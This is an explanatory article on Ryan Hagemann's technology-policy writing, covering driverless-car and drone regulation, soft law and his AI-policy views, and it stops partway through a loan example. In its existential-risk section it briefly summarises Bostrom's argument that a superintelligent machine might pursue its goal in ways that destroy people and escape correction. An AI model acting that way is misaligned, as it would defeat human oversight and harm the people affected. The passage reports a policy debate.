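# Ryan Hagemann: his career and writing on technology policy, from the Niskanen Center to IBM

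## Education, career in outline and the driverless-car paper with Adam Thierer

Ryan Hagemann is an American technology policy specialist who has written on driverless cars, drones and artificial intelligence, at first for think tanks in and around Washington and later for IBM. Most of that writing is about how far new technologies need binding rules written in advance, and how far voluntary standards, market pressure and later lawsuits can control them.

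Hard law means statutes, treaties and formal regulations that courts or agencies can enforce directly, such as a speed limit. Soft law means guidance, standards, codes of conduct and other arrangements that create expectations of behaviour although nobody can directly enforce them. An agency's published advice on how to test a driverless car is an example. Hagemann's early work rests on permissionless innovation, the principle that governments should allow new technologies and business models by default and deal with problems as they appear.

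Hagemann has a BA in international relations, foreign policy and security studies from Boston University and a Master of Public Policy in science and technology policy from George Mason University, according to his staff profile at the International Center for Law and Economics. He moved to Washington in 2013. In a post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he attributes the move to Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, and recalls finding almost no technology policy jobs in libertarian circles.

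Hagemann entered technology policy through the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University devoted to "market-oriented ideas", according to the university's *The Mercatus Center*. He was a Frédéric Bastiat Fellow there in 2014 and 2015, which made him a student affiliate rather than a member of the research staff. The Mercatus Center's *Graduate Student Fellowships* describes a one-year competitive programme for graduate students, and *An Interview with Megan Hansen, Bastiat Fellow* (America's Future, 2015) put the total award at up to $5,000, including travel and lodging.

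By about March 2016 he was an analyst at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank where he later directed technology policy. He was also an adjunct fellow at TechFreedom. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's speaker profile of him describes TechFreedom as a libertarian nonprofit, and TechFreedom describes itself as a non-partisan technology think tank. He moved to ICLE as a senior policy fellow in May 2019. He later joined IBM, where he has been a technology policy executive and co-director of the IBM Policy Lab. He has also written for newspapers and magazines, including *Wired* in May 2017.

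### The driverless-car paper

Adam Thierer, Hagemann's co-author, was a senior research fellow at Mercatus and is now at the R Street Institute, another Washington think tank. He has covered digital policy since 1991, and the R Street Institute's page *Adam Thierer* lists *Permissionless Innovation* among his books. *Removing Roadblocks to Intelligent Vehicles and Driverless Cars* appeared as a Mercatus working paper in September 2014 (Thierer and Hagemann, 2014) and then under the same title in the *Wake Forest Journal of Law & Policy* (Thierer and Hagemann, 2015). Mercatus working papers carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own. The framework was plainly Thierer's, since the paper cites his 2014 book when it defines permissionless innovation.

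Driverless cars were experimental at the time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sorted cars into five levels of automation, from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 4, where the passenger only enters a destination. Google's test car was at level 3, meaning it drove itself under some conditions with a human ready to take over. Michigan, California and Florida allowed testing, and Nevada had a licensing scheme. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had argued that automated vehicles were probably already lawful in most of the country. So Thierer and Hagemann were largely defending a freedom developers already had against rules that legislators might write.

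Thierer and Hagemann begin their case for driverless cars with the death toll. In 2012, 33,561 people died on US roads and 2,362,000 were injured, in about 5.6 million reported crashes. Of those deaths, 10,322 were in crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers. The Eno Center for Transportation, a research group they cite heavily, reported that driver error is believed to be the main reason for over 90% of crashes. They reason that a computer with good sensors recalculates its position in fractions of a second and is "bound to respond better than the average driver". They do not claim that it would outperform an alert driver in every situation, since their case requires only that it replace bad drivers.

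Eno also supplied projections of the benefit. If driverless cars made up 10% of the vehicles on the road, they would save 1,100 lives a year; at 50% the figure rises to 9,600, and at 90% to 21,700. The comprehensive savings from avoided crashes run from $17.7 billion a year at the lowest adoption rate to $355.4 billion at the highest. (Anyone quoting the article should take the time savings from its table, which has 1,680 million hours a year at 50% adoption. The running text has lost the word "million".)

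### Why the authors oppose proof in advance

Thierer and Hagemann contrast permissionless innovation with the precautionary principle, which they define as the belief that governments should restrict an innovation until its developers prove that it will cause no harm. They define harm broadly, including harm to cultural norms and traditions as well as people. In its summary of *Removing Roadblocks to Intelligent Vehicles and Driverless Cars*, the Mercatus Center concludes that regulators should not demand such proof.

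The reasoning comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who called the precautionary attitude "trial without error". Nobody can know how a new technology will turn out before trying it, so a rule that requires certainty beforehand forbids the trial and leaves the old hazards in place. If driverless cars would save lives, each year of delay means deaths they would have prevented, and regulators never record those deaths as a result of the regulation.

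Hagemann and Thierer want "bottom-up" solutions, as they call them, in place of advance approval. Under this approach, developers put the technology into use, and the people closest to any problems respond first. Manufacturers fix faults to protect their reputations, insurers price the risk, industry groups write best practices, and courts decide who pays for injuries. Legislators step in only if serious problems persist, and only after weighing the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. In a later blog post, they traced the model to the Clinton administration's 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which relied on voluntary agreements and on multistakeholder processes, in which companies, officials, academics and civil society groups meet to work out shared norms.

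As an exception to the principle, government may stop an invention if someone can make a compelling case that it poses a serious and immediate threat to public well-being. Thierer and Hagemann do not explain how a regulator would make that case against driverless cars when no one has yet been required to test them to a common standard.

Their recommendations are milder than their rhetoric. They ask legislators to let laws that inhibit experimentation expire, adapt driver licensing, keep radio spectrum open to flexible use and avoid special taxes such as the 1.875 cents a mile that a Washington, D.C. council member proposed in 2012. They also approve of NHTSA's 2013 soft-law policy statement, in which the agency advised states against setting safety standards for self-driving technology but offered principles for testing it. These included a safe handover to the driver and a record of what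 the automated system was doing in a crash.

### Liability, privacy, security and ethics

On liability, Thierer and Hagemann trust the tort system, the body of law under which injured people sue for compensation, because it acts after harm has occurred and can adapt. Tort law doesn't fit neatly into the division between hard and soft law, since judges develop much of it case by case but their judgments are binding. Thierer and Hagemann expect responsibility to move from drivers to manufacturers, because manufacturers will hold the data and will be, in economists' terms, the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent a harm most cheaply. Car insurance would then come to resemble product liability insurance. If people stop owning cars and order rides instead, much of the responsibility would pass to the fleet's owner.

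Two attorneys, John F. O'Rourke and Patrick Soon, feared that such a shift could bankrupt the industry and suggested that legislators might have to grant it immunity. Thierer and Hagemann concede that the worry may be valid in a country as litigious as the United States but, to their credit, call immunity a last resort. Their argument relies on lawsuits to discipline companies, so it would fail if the companies could not be sued.

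Hagemann and Thierer treat companies and the state very differently on privacy, because governments can fine, tax and imprison people. They recommend that companies voluntarily give clear notice and obtain consent, collect only the data needed for core functions, keep it briefly and share little with third parties. They expect self-regulation, tort law, oversight by the Federal Trade Commission and bad publicity to keep firms honest. For police and intelligence agencies they want binding legal limits, including a reform of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 so that officials need a warrant, based on probable cause, before reading privately held data. This emphasis on restraining the state fits the reason Hagemann gives for coming to Washington. But the two positions are in tension, since the paper also quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh's warning that government can easily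 demand what the private sector gathers, which is a reason to limit private collection too.

Thierer and Hagemann judge the fear of car hacking "likely overblown". The problem predated driverless cars, since most cars then on the road already contained dozens of computers and were open to attack. They also discuss the possibility that a trucking firm could tamper with a rival's automated convoy to waste its fuel. Researchers had calculated that such an attack would raise a target vehicle's energy use by an average of 42%, but Thierer and Hagemann answer that it matters only where vehicles travel in tight platoons. They add that carmakers have reputations to protect, while NHTSA expected the first phase of its own cybersecurity research to take three to four years. Hagemann later applied the same reasoning, in a piece he wrote alone, to a bill from Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal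 that would have set federal security and privacy standards for cars and put a "Cyber Dashboard" rating on each one. He questioned whether consumers needed such a law.

The paper's section on ethics is its least developed. The philosopher Patrick Lin had pointed out that programmers must decide in advance what a car does when every option ends in a crash, and that this decision may determine who dies. Thierer and Hagemann reply that such cases are very rare, that the total number of lives saved matters more, and that the details belong to future research. That is a fair answer to anyone who would ban the cars on these grounds, but it doesn't help the engineer, who still has to write the code, or the public, which may want a say in it.

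### How well the safety argument holds up

Everything above depends on driverless cars being safer than human drivers, which nobody had shown by 2014. Eno's projections are based on that assumption, so they cannot be evidence for it. The 90% figure for driver error does not settle the matter either. Driverless cars would eliminate drivers' mistakes, but their software would introduce others, and nobody knew how often those would occur.

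The paper's main road evidence is that Google's cars had covered more than 700,000 miles without a crash by April 2014. Americans were then dying on the road at a rate of 1.11 per 100 million vehicle miles, according to *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2015), comments on drone rules that Hagemann and Thierer wrote with Eli Dourado, another technology policy scholar. At that rate, human drivers cover about 90 million miles for each death. Google's total was less than 1% of this distance, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence of how the cars' fatality rate compared with that of human drivers. To conclude with 95% confidence that the cars were no deadlier, Google would have needed about 270 million miles without a fatality.

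Minor crashes make a better test because they are more frequent, but they are still too rare for a reliable one. The 2012 statistics imply about one reported crash for every half-million miles of ordinary driving, so average motorists would have had only one or two over the same distance. The Google car also had a person ready to take control, so its clean record was the result of the car and the human together.

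The paper's better evidence concerns devices that help a human drive. Engineers at Virginia Tech studied 2,848 collisions that followed unintended lane departures and estimated that warning systems could have prevented 30.3% of them. Another study estimated that forward-collision warnings could prevent between 9% and 53% of rear-end collisions. These estimates are good reasons to welcome warning systems, but they provide little evidence about cars with nobody at the wheel.

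The argument that delay kills people therefore depends on the cars being safer than human drivers. If they are more dangerous, deploying them too soon will kill people, including pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to take part in the trial. Claybrook and Kildare, writing in *Science* after the 2016 road-death figures came out, accepted that the technology could reduce deaths substantially but still wanted immediate federal safeguards for testing and deployment. Thierer and Hagemann leave little room for that position. Requiring a developer to give reasonable evidence that its car is no worse than a human driver is a moderate demand, between requiring proof of no harm and requiring no proof at all.

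The history of road safety also partly supports the critics. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the fall in American road deaths after the 1970s to better technology and to political pressure from safety campaigners. Thierer and Hagemann describe the automobile's history mostly as one of innovation and adaptation, and leave out the campaigners.

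Still, the arithmetic supports Hagemann and Thierer on one important point. No company can drive 270 million miles on a test track in any reasonable time, so a regulator who required statistical proof about deaths before allowing driverless cars onto public roads would probably never get it. Some learning has to happen in traffic. That is a reason to deploy the cars in stages and report crashes carefully, in line with the NHTSA principles they praised, but it is far from enough to justify what they call "generally unabated" progress.

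### The drone comments of 2015

On 24 April 2015 Hagemann, Dourado and Thierer applied the same reasoning to a rule proposed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The rule would let small drones fly commercially, but only in daylight and within the operator's sight, with one aircraft per operator, no external loads and no flights over people uninvolved in the operation. They objected that the agency had counted the risks of looser rules but ignored the benefits. Executive Order 12866 required the agency to weigh both and to consider not regulating at all.

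Some of their points are strong because they are specific. Thermal cameras find lost people best at night, when the air is coolest, so a ban on night flights would hinder searches, and the FAA should have estimated that effect. They calculated that a very small drone flying below 100 feet, even as close as one mile from an airport, would stay clear of aircraft approaching at an angle above 1.085 degrees; the usual angle is about 3 degrees. They also proposed that the FAA consider liability in court for accidents over crowds as an alternative to prohibition, the same approach they had proposed for cars.

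Their comparison of drones with delivery trucks is weaker. They observe that trucks add to traffic deaths, while nobody had reported a death from a parcel dropped by a drone, so drone delivery might be safer per parcel. But hardly any drones were delivering parcels in 2015, so their clean record, like Google's over 700,000 miles, was based on too little use. In the comments, they accept that safety "can merit some precautionary policies", and they support the FAA in declining to require airworthiness certificates for small drones or commercial pilot certificates for their operators.

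## The Niskanen Center and the 2018 article on soft law

At the Niskanen Center, Hagemann developed the approach of the driverless-car paper into a general account of how American agencies govern new technology. Jerry Taylor, formerly of the libertarian Cato Institute, founded the Center in 2014. It is named after the economist William Niskanen, a former chairman of Cato. The Center addresses lawmakers and agencies directly, through comments on proposed policies and statements on bills, and much of Hagemann's writing took those forms.

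The Center was publishing his work by November 2015. He was a technology and civil liberties policy analyst there, then director of technology policy by May 2017 and senior director for policy by July 2018. He has also been a senior fellow of the Center.

Of the twenty posts on Hagemann's Niskanen author page from September 2017 to November 2018, seven concern driverless cars or road safety, and others deal with gene therapy, antitrust and the launch of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket. Earlier, he and his colleague Joshua Hampson wrote *Encryption, Trust, and the Online Economy* (2015), a paper on the economic benefits of encryption. Hagemann and Stapp (2018) repeat its main figures in *International Internet Policy Priorities*. They write that online banking, an industry of more than $40 trillion, would have grown far less without strong encryption, and that online purchases worth over $3.3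 trillion in 2013 depended on it. These figures measure the business that passes through encrypted channels, but the value encryption adds must be much smaller, because people would have made many of the same purchases in shops.

### The article and its model

*Soft Law for Hard Problems* appeared in the *Colorado Technology Law Journal* in 2018. Hagemann wrote it with Thierer and Jennifer Huddleston Skees, a legal fellow at the Mercatus Center who now publishes as Jennifer Huddleston. The article contends that soft law has already become the dominant way of governing new technology, at least in the United States. Hagemann had also published a solo article, *New Rules for New Frontiers*, in the *Washburn Law Journal* that spring.

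They distinguish hard law from soft law mainly by procedure. A federal agency making an ordinary rule has to publish a proposal and take public comments, and for the costliest rules it has to compare benefits with costs. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews most agencies' rules if they are likely to have an economic effect of $100 million or more a year. Soft law mostly doesn't go through these steps, according to the working draft that Hagemann and Stapp attached to their comments. The three authors hesitate to use enforceability as the test, because companies often obey soft law for fear that hard law will follow.

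Hagemann's model is again the 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Hagemann, Majkut and colleagues (2018), in *The Policymaker's Guide to Emerging Technologies*, a Niskanen guide, give it as four principles:

1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on new technologies.
3. Where government has to be involved, it should provide a legal environment for commerce that is predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple.
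4. Government should recognise the unique qualities of new technologies.

The original has a fifth principle, on promoting electronic commerce globally, and its second and fourth refer only to electronic commerce and the Internet. Extending them to every new technology is a large step, because a badly designed car or gene therapy can kill people, whereas a badly run online shop may lose its customers' money.

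The Internet's growth after 1997 is also weaker evidence for soft law than Hagemann suggests. Congress had already passed a statute, which is hard law, protecting online services from liability for much of what their users post. Hagemann and Stapp themselves write that the business models of many such services are viable only with that protection.

### From a new technology to a rule

The process begins with the pacing problem, legal scholars' term for technology changing faster than legislators and agencies can respond. Hagemann, Skees and Thierer give four reasons hard law is slow. Agencies take a long time to act, old rules accumulate, several agencies share responsibility for one product, and officials know too little about it. They connect this with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, nobody can foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are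 clear, people depend on it so heavily that changing it is expensive. In slides for a February 2018 conference, the three add that companies can now move to friendlier jurisdictions or, like Uber, defy rules they dislike.

An agency that can't write a rule in time can use quicker tools, such as publishing guidance, consulting companies informally or letting them test a product under relaxed rules in a "sandbox". It can also press companies to change their behaviour, known as jawboning, or threaten to regulate them. Agencies have long used such tools. The predecessor of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was issuing advisory decisions on food in 1906, and by 2018 the FDA was releasing more than 100 guidance documents a year.

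Such tools work because the agency or Congress could do something harsher. Hagemann and his co-authors compare hard law to the sword of Damocles, which need not fall to have an effect. They cite a 2000 federal appeals court ruling that a guidance document is "for all practical purposes 'binding'" if an agency treats it as controlling.

Hagemann and his co-authors call the specific outputs of soft law "soft criteria". Examples are best-practice documents, voluntary standards and agency policy statements. Agencies, trade associations, universities and think tanks all draft them. A draft has little authority at first and gains it in the meetings of a multistakeholder process. In the Niskanen guide, Hagemann and his colleagues treat these meetings as a filter, because a proposal that can't win some degree of consensus goes no further. Pressure from regulators also limits what the participants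 can realistically agree on.

The usual host is the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. Hagemann prefers a host without the power to make rules, since companies will then take part without fear of being regulated for what they say. Partly for that reason, he welcomed the AI in Government Act of 2018 in a post for the Niskanen Center (2018). The bill would have created a forum for emerging technology within the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying and property. But if companies comply because they fear regulation, as the sword of Damocles image implies, a forum that removes the fear also removes a reason to comply, so the threat presumably has to come from another agency.

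Companies may adopt the criteria that pass the filter as voluntary standards, and outside bodies may then hold them to those standards. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can bring a deception case against a company that breaks a public promise. Legislators and agencies may instead turn the criteria into binding rules. Hagemann and colleagues say that the technology sector mostly took the voluntary approach over the previous quarter-century, and they approve of that choice.

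### The software bill of materials

One NTIA process, on software bills of materials, has followed both paths. A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software, many of which come from other people's code. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, a hospital or bank that has these lists can quickly check whether it is exposed.

In July 2018, while *Soft Law for Hard Problems* was awaiting publication, the NTIA began inviting software companies, their customers and security researchers to work out what such a list should contain. The NTIA could not require anyone to produce one. By the end of 2019, working groups had published basic definitions and formats, and some hospitals and medical device makers had tried exchanging the lists.

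Then Russian intelligence broke into federal agencies through SolarWinds software. In May 2021 President Biden responded with Executive Order 14028, in which he told the Commerce Department to define the minimum contents of a software bill of materials. The NTIA published *The Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials* that July. In December 2022 Congress required manufacturers seeking FDA authorisation for internet-connected medical devices to provide a software bill of materials. For most other software sold in the United States, the lists are still voluntary or agreed between seller and buyer.

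The case partly supports Hagemann. The participants had settled much of the technical detail before anybody wrote a binding rule, and the rule-makers could use it. The case gives less support to his preference for the voluntary approach, because medical-device makers had no firm duty until Congress passed a statute more than four years after the first meeting.

### The costs Hagemann concedes

Hagemann (2018), in *All Roads Lead to Soft Law*, summarises his Washburn article and names three possible costs. Soft law can reduce long-term legal certainty, since courts seldom get the chance to settle what it means. It can erode trust in institutions and give industry new ways to capture its regulators, which means bending them to its own interests. It can also let policy entrepreneurs who are hostile to technology influence the rules. (A policy entrepreneur is someone who works to get a favoured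 idea adopted.)

But he lists openings for *pro-innovation* policy entrepreneurs among the benefits. He counts the same opening as a benefit or a drawback depending on who uses it, and someone who doesn't already share his view of innovation has no reason to classify it that way.

Uncertainty is the most awkward drawback of soft law for him, because he recommends soft law partly to reduce it. In *'Soft Law' Is Eating the World*, an essay that the Mercatus Center published in October 2018, the three authors report that Audi would not offer the self-driving function of its new A8 in the United States. No rule clearly prohibited it, but doubt about the rules deterred the company. The Department of Transportation had by then issued three versions of its guidance on automated vehicles. In the third, officials said they would no longer assume that a driver is human, and outlined how they would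 update the federal safety standards. Those standards are hard law, so the department could not change them through guidance alone.

### Objections from right and left

Conservatives object that soft law lets agencies exercise power that Congress never gave them and that hardly anyone reviews. Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls such measures "regulatory dark matter". The institute's *Limits of 'Soft Law' Approach to Tech Regulation*, a response to an op-ed by Huddleston, raises the question of whether regulation of new technology can be voluntary and non-coercive.

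Hagemann and his co-authors largely share the worry. In their conference slides, they warn of "soft despotism" and list safeguards: OIRA would review guidance documents, agencies would publish annual transparency reports, Congress could cut the budgets of agencies that abuse their power, and judges would defer less to agencies' readings of the law. Huddleston (2023) later concluded that the courts are the most likely check on abuse.

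The following year the Supreme Court did reduce deference when *Loper Bright* ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. This probably matters less for soft law than for ordinary rules, because judges already gave guidance weaker deference. A company may also have no document to challenge when an official makes a threat in a private meeting.

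Progressives have the opposite complaint, that voluntary standards protect the public too weakly. The NTIA's talks on facial recognition are a good example for them. In 2015 nine privacy and consumer groups walked out because industry participants would not accept that companies should generally obtain consent before using the technology to identify people. The remaining participants finished a set of best practices in 2016. The 2018 article lists those best practices among its examples of modern soft law, but a process that depends on consensus did not work well there.

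Evidence from other fields supports this. In *Environmental Soft Law As a Governance Strategy*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese examined voluntary schemes for environmental management, sustainable forestry and energy-efficient buildings, and found that the effects of soft law can be quite limited. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* defends soft law but reports that about two-thirds of the AI programmes examined had no public mechanism to ensure that their promises were kept. The programmes that worked better had credible indirect enforcement and were widely seen as legitimate.

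In the American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About "Soft Law"*, Hagemann replies to the left that agencies remain as a backstop against the worst abuses. He also cites Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, whose 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* proposed giving public interest groups the regulator's information, a seat at the negotiating table and the same right as the regulator to sue. An NTIA meeting offers the seat and perhaps some of the information, but not the right to sue, which would give a group some leverage after it had lost the argument.

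The three authors reply to both camps that Congress is deadlocked and something has to fill the gap. They note that bills to create a national framework for driverless cars had stalled, and that injured people could still sue and regulators could still order recalls. This is a fair answer to anyone who would wait for Congress, but it doesn't adequately address those who want agencies to use powers they already have. The Department of Transportation, for example, could write safety standards for automated vehicles.

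### Description and recommendation

In their abstract, Hagemann, Skees and Thierer predict that "for better or worse" soft law will become the norm for many technologies. They are careful to separate this prediction from the claim that soft law should spread, which would need different evidence. They support the prediction with what they call a partial inventory of examples. The inventory shows that soft law is common, but they would have to compare soft and hard law over time to show that one is displacing the other. The FDA has long used guidance, which suggests that some of what they describe is a long-standing practice.

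The three authors recommend soft law as a second choice. In their slides, they call their conclusions "somewhat reluctant" and ask policymakers to consider other reforms first. One would put the burden of proof on whoever opposes a new technology, and another would make technology regulations expire within two years. They accept soft law because they think it is better than the available alternatives.

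Hagemann is much less reluctant about soft law in his Niskanen work. He told Congress and the Commerce Department that it should continue to govern new technologies. In the Niskanen guide, he and his colleagues recommend extending it to health care and manufacturing, even though they concede that its net benefit to the broader economy is unclear and claim strong evidence only for the technology sector.

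The July 2018 comments also suggest that Hagemann did not think soft law was harmless. In them, he and Stapp advise the US government not to accept vague international privacy standards "even if only nonbinding". That advice makes sense if nonbinding norms tend to bind people in practice, but if they do, conservatives have good reason to worry about American agencies that issue them.

### Soft law for AI in 2026

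In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government assessment up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing. In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Liu (2026) calls the order a textbook example of soft law and a good starting point, but says policy should not stop there.

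Liu compares two earlier attempts to turn voluntary frameworks into binding ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014. Federal auditors based their checks on it in 2016, and in 2017 President Trump required federal agencies to use it, with their technology budgets at stake. Several states later gave organisations that follow such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights began in a similar way in 2012, but no member of Congress sponsored a 2015 draft law to enforce it. Liu attributes the difference to the government's leverage. It controls its own agencies and can set terms for its contractors, but it had no such leverage over Facebook or Google on privacy. Because AI companies want federal contracts, Liu expects that voluntary AI frameworks could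 become binding in the same way as the cybersecurity one.

Hagemann was content to leave most soft criteria voluntary, whereas Liu sees voluntary rules as a step toward enforceable ones. Liu's position is stronger, at least where a failure could do serious harm, because a company can abandon a voluntary commitment just when keeping it becomes expensive.

The order may already be less voluntary than its text suggests. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again by 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This is close to what Hagemann and his co-authors meant by the sword of Damocles, except that the government went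 beyond a threat in Anthropic's case. It also supports the conservative objection, since companies now face something like a licensing system that Congress never enacted.

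## His AI policy views at Niskanen, 2016 to 2018

Hagemann's fullest statement on artificial intelligence from these years is Part IV of *The Policymaker's Guide to Emerging Technologies*, which the Niskanen Center released on 13 November 2018. He wrote the guide with Joseph Majkut, Samuel Hammond and Alec Stapp, but much of the AI chapter grew out of comments and articles he had published since 2016. The *Guide* calls AI a "nexus technology" because progress in it speeds up progress in driverless cars, medicine and other fields. It argues that policymakers should be especially sceptical of a broad rule on AI because such a rule would slow all of those fields at once. The same fact can also support a broad rule, since a fault in a widely used technology spreads to whatever relies on it.

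### Existential risk

Hagemann and his colleagues write that AI "does not pose an existential threat to civilization", while acknowledging that some people will disagree. They give almost no argument for this claim, remarking only that stories of doom make good clickbait and better films. They advise officials to avoid worst-case scenarios and talk about AI's benefits, so that investors have the certainty to keep funding research, a reason for calm language that applies whether or not the danger is real.

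His earlier pieces contain more reasoning. In *A Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), his comments to the White House science office, Hagemann wrote that it was unclear whether a runaway malevolent AI was even possible. He argued that existing systems did narrow tasks such as web search and that nobody could quantify the risk, so officials should not talk as if they knew of one. He cited the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. But a danger nobody can measure is not necessarily small. Hagemann was also more generous to AI's benefits, counting better autism screening and personalised medicine in its favour when both were still largely prospects.

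He added that researchers were already thinking about the problem, citing among other sources a research agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute works on such questions because it considers uncontrolled AI a grave danger, so its agenda is odd evidence that governments don't need to address that danger.

In *The Creeping Hysteria Over Artificial Intelligence*, Hagemann (2017) responded to a poll of 2,200 American adults in which 73% of Democrats, 74% of Republicans and 65% of independents wanted national regulation of AI. He explained the result with a "panic cycle", in which fear of a new technology rises and then fades as people get used to it. Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) had devised the cycle for fears about privacy. In a second post that July, Hagemann listed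 the automobile among the technologies that people once feared and now find indispensable. The automobile is a poor example of a groundless fear, since his own paper on driverless cars had begun with the death toll on American roads.

In his July post, *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?*, Hagemann (2017) replied to Elon Musk, who had urged American governors to regulate AI pre-emptively. Hagemann cited a forecast from the Obama White House that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years. He also expected strict rules to push research abroad.

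The opposing case did not depend on advanced AI arriving soon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more capable than people might pursue its goal in ways that destroy them, and that its designers might not get a second chance to correct it. If Bostrom is right, 20 years may be a short time to prepare. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", a remark that CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence* quotes to urge scepticism.

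Hagemann considered the argument for hedging against a small chance of disaster, and his objection was practical. When Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, asked Musk which regulations he wanted, Musk suggested an agency to study the matter, followed by rules to protect public safety. Hagemann was right that this was thin. Still, the lack of a good policy in 2017 was not evidence that the danger was unreal, and an agency that only studied AI would have cost little. By the time of the guide, Hagemann had gone from doubting that such a catastrophe was possible to denying it, and he and his colleagues cite no new evidence for the change.

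By 2026 some AI company heads were asking for the kind of limits Hagemann had opposed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving government the power to block risky training. The same month, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. President Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax" in September, the Associated Press reported, but by early November he did not mind guardrails, according to Reuters.

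### Advertising and medical devices

Most of the AI chapter is about ordinary commercial uses. For online advertising, Hagemann and his colleagues want to keep self-regulation through bodies such as the Digital Advertising Alliance, which audits its members against a code. They oppose general privacy laws like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They cite a 2010 McKinsey estimate that consumers received about 85% of the surplus value from ad-funded Internet services, and note that 15 of the world's 25 largest technology companies were American and only three European. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, so it can't have caused that gap. Europe's older privacy rules may have contributed, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of differences in venture capital or market size.

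On medical software, they draw on comments that Hagemann and Anastasia Greenberg sent to the Food and Drug Administration in July 2018. The agency was testing a scheme to vet the companies that make such software, with less review of each product. Greenberg and Hagemann wanted the scheme to cover AI explicitly, and proposed replacing its vague risk categories with a score:

risk = (severity of the condition + share of users who have it + error rate) / 3

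Each term runs from 0 to 1. A number is easier to check than an official's impression, but this formula adds terms that should probably be multiplied. Suppose half of a device's users have a potentially lethal condition. If the device never errs, it scores (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.50, and if it is wrong one time in five, it scores 0.57, so the formula hardly distinguishes a perfect device from a dangerous one. Multiplying the terms would give 0 and 0.10.

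### Accountability instead of transparency

Algorithmic transparency is the demand that the inner workings of automated decision systems be open to inspection. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, favoured it. EPIC (2018) advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to seek legislative authority for algorithmic transparency and to publish the formula behind a tennis rating used to score young athletes secretly.

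Hagemann had set out his objections the previous November in *Algorithms With Minds of Their Own*, a *Wall Street Journal* article written with Curt Levey, president of the Committee for Justice, a legal advocacy group. Levey and Hagemann (2017) argue that disclosure would reveal little. A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between its artificial neurons, and they say reading the weights is only slightly more informative than examining the connections in a person's brain. Disclosure could also expose trade secrets and help people game the system. In the guide, Hagemann and his colleagues add that requiring officials to review code in advance would raise First Amendment problems.

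Levey and Hagemann propose accountability instead, and give it four parts:

- **Explainability:** someone can give non-technical reasons for a decision.
- **Confidence measures:** the system reports how certain it is that a decision is accurate.
- **Procedural regularity:** the system applies the same process every time.
- **Responsibility:** people have an accessible way to dispute decisions that harm them.

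Their main example is Levey's work at HNC Software, where he patented a way to produce reasons and confidence measures for a neural network that evaluated credit applications. The example shows that companies can build such tools, but it is weaker evidence that they will do so voluntarily. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already required American lenders to explain refusals, which probably helped create the demand.

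The guide's framework comes from Joshua New and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, New and Castro (2018) define algorithmic accountability as the principle that the operator, whoever deploys an algorithm, must be able to verify that it acts as intended and to find and correct harmful outcomes. They hold the operator responsible, rather than the developer, because a biased program harms nobody until someone uses it. Hagemann and his colleagues adopt the definition and expect the operator to give a high-level explanation of a decision. They don't mention an accessible way to dispute the decision, which Hagemann had included a year earlier.

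New and Castro favor transparency more than Hagemann does. Levey and Hagemann open their case against disclosure with the risk scores that courts use in sentencing. New and Castro point out that many of these tools are fairly simple and do not change as they run, so inspection can show how much each factor counts. They think it may be necessary to require open-source code in the courts. Their position is better on this example, because the objection that weights are unreadable applies to large neural networks, and a defendant facing prison has a strong claim to know how a simple formula produced the score.

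Hagemann and his colleagues also complain that critics apply a double standard by demanding explanations from AI that nobody demands from people. That is mistaken in lending, at least, where the credit law applies to human loan officers too. There is also some tension in their position, since they describe the exact reasons for a neural network's decision as "functionally impossible" to explain but still expect the operator to offer an explanation. A general account may be feasible, but someone has to check that it describes what the system did and is not just a plausible story.

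### A refused loan under the test

A loan application is a good test case for the framework. In comments on a draft FTC policy statement, the ACLU (2026) says that AI models help to allocate favourable credit terms, among other things. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant and no employee looks at the file.

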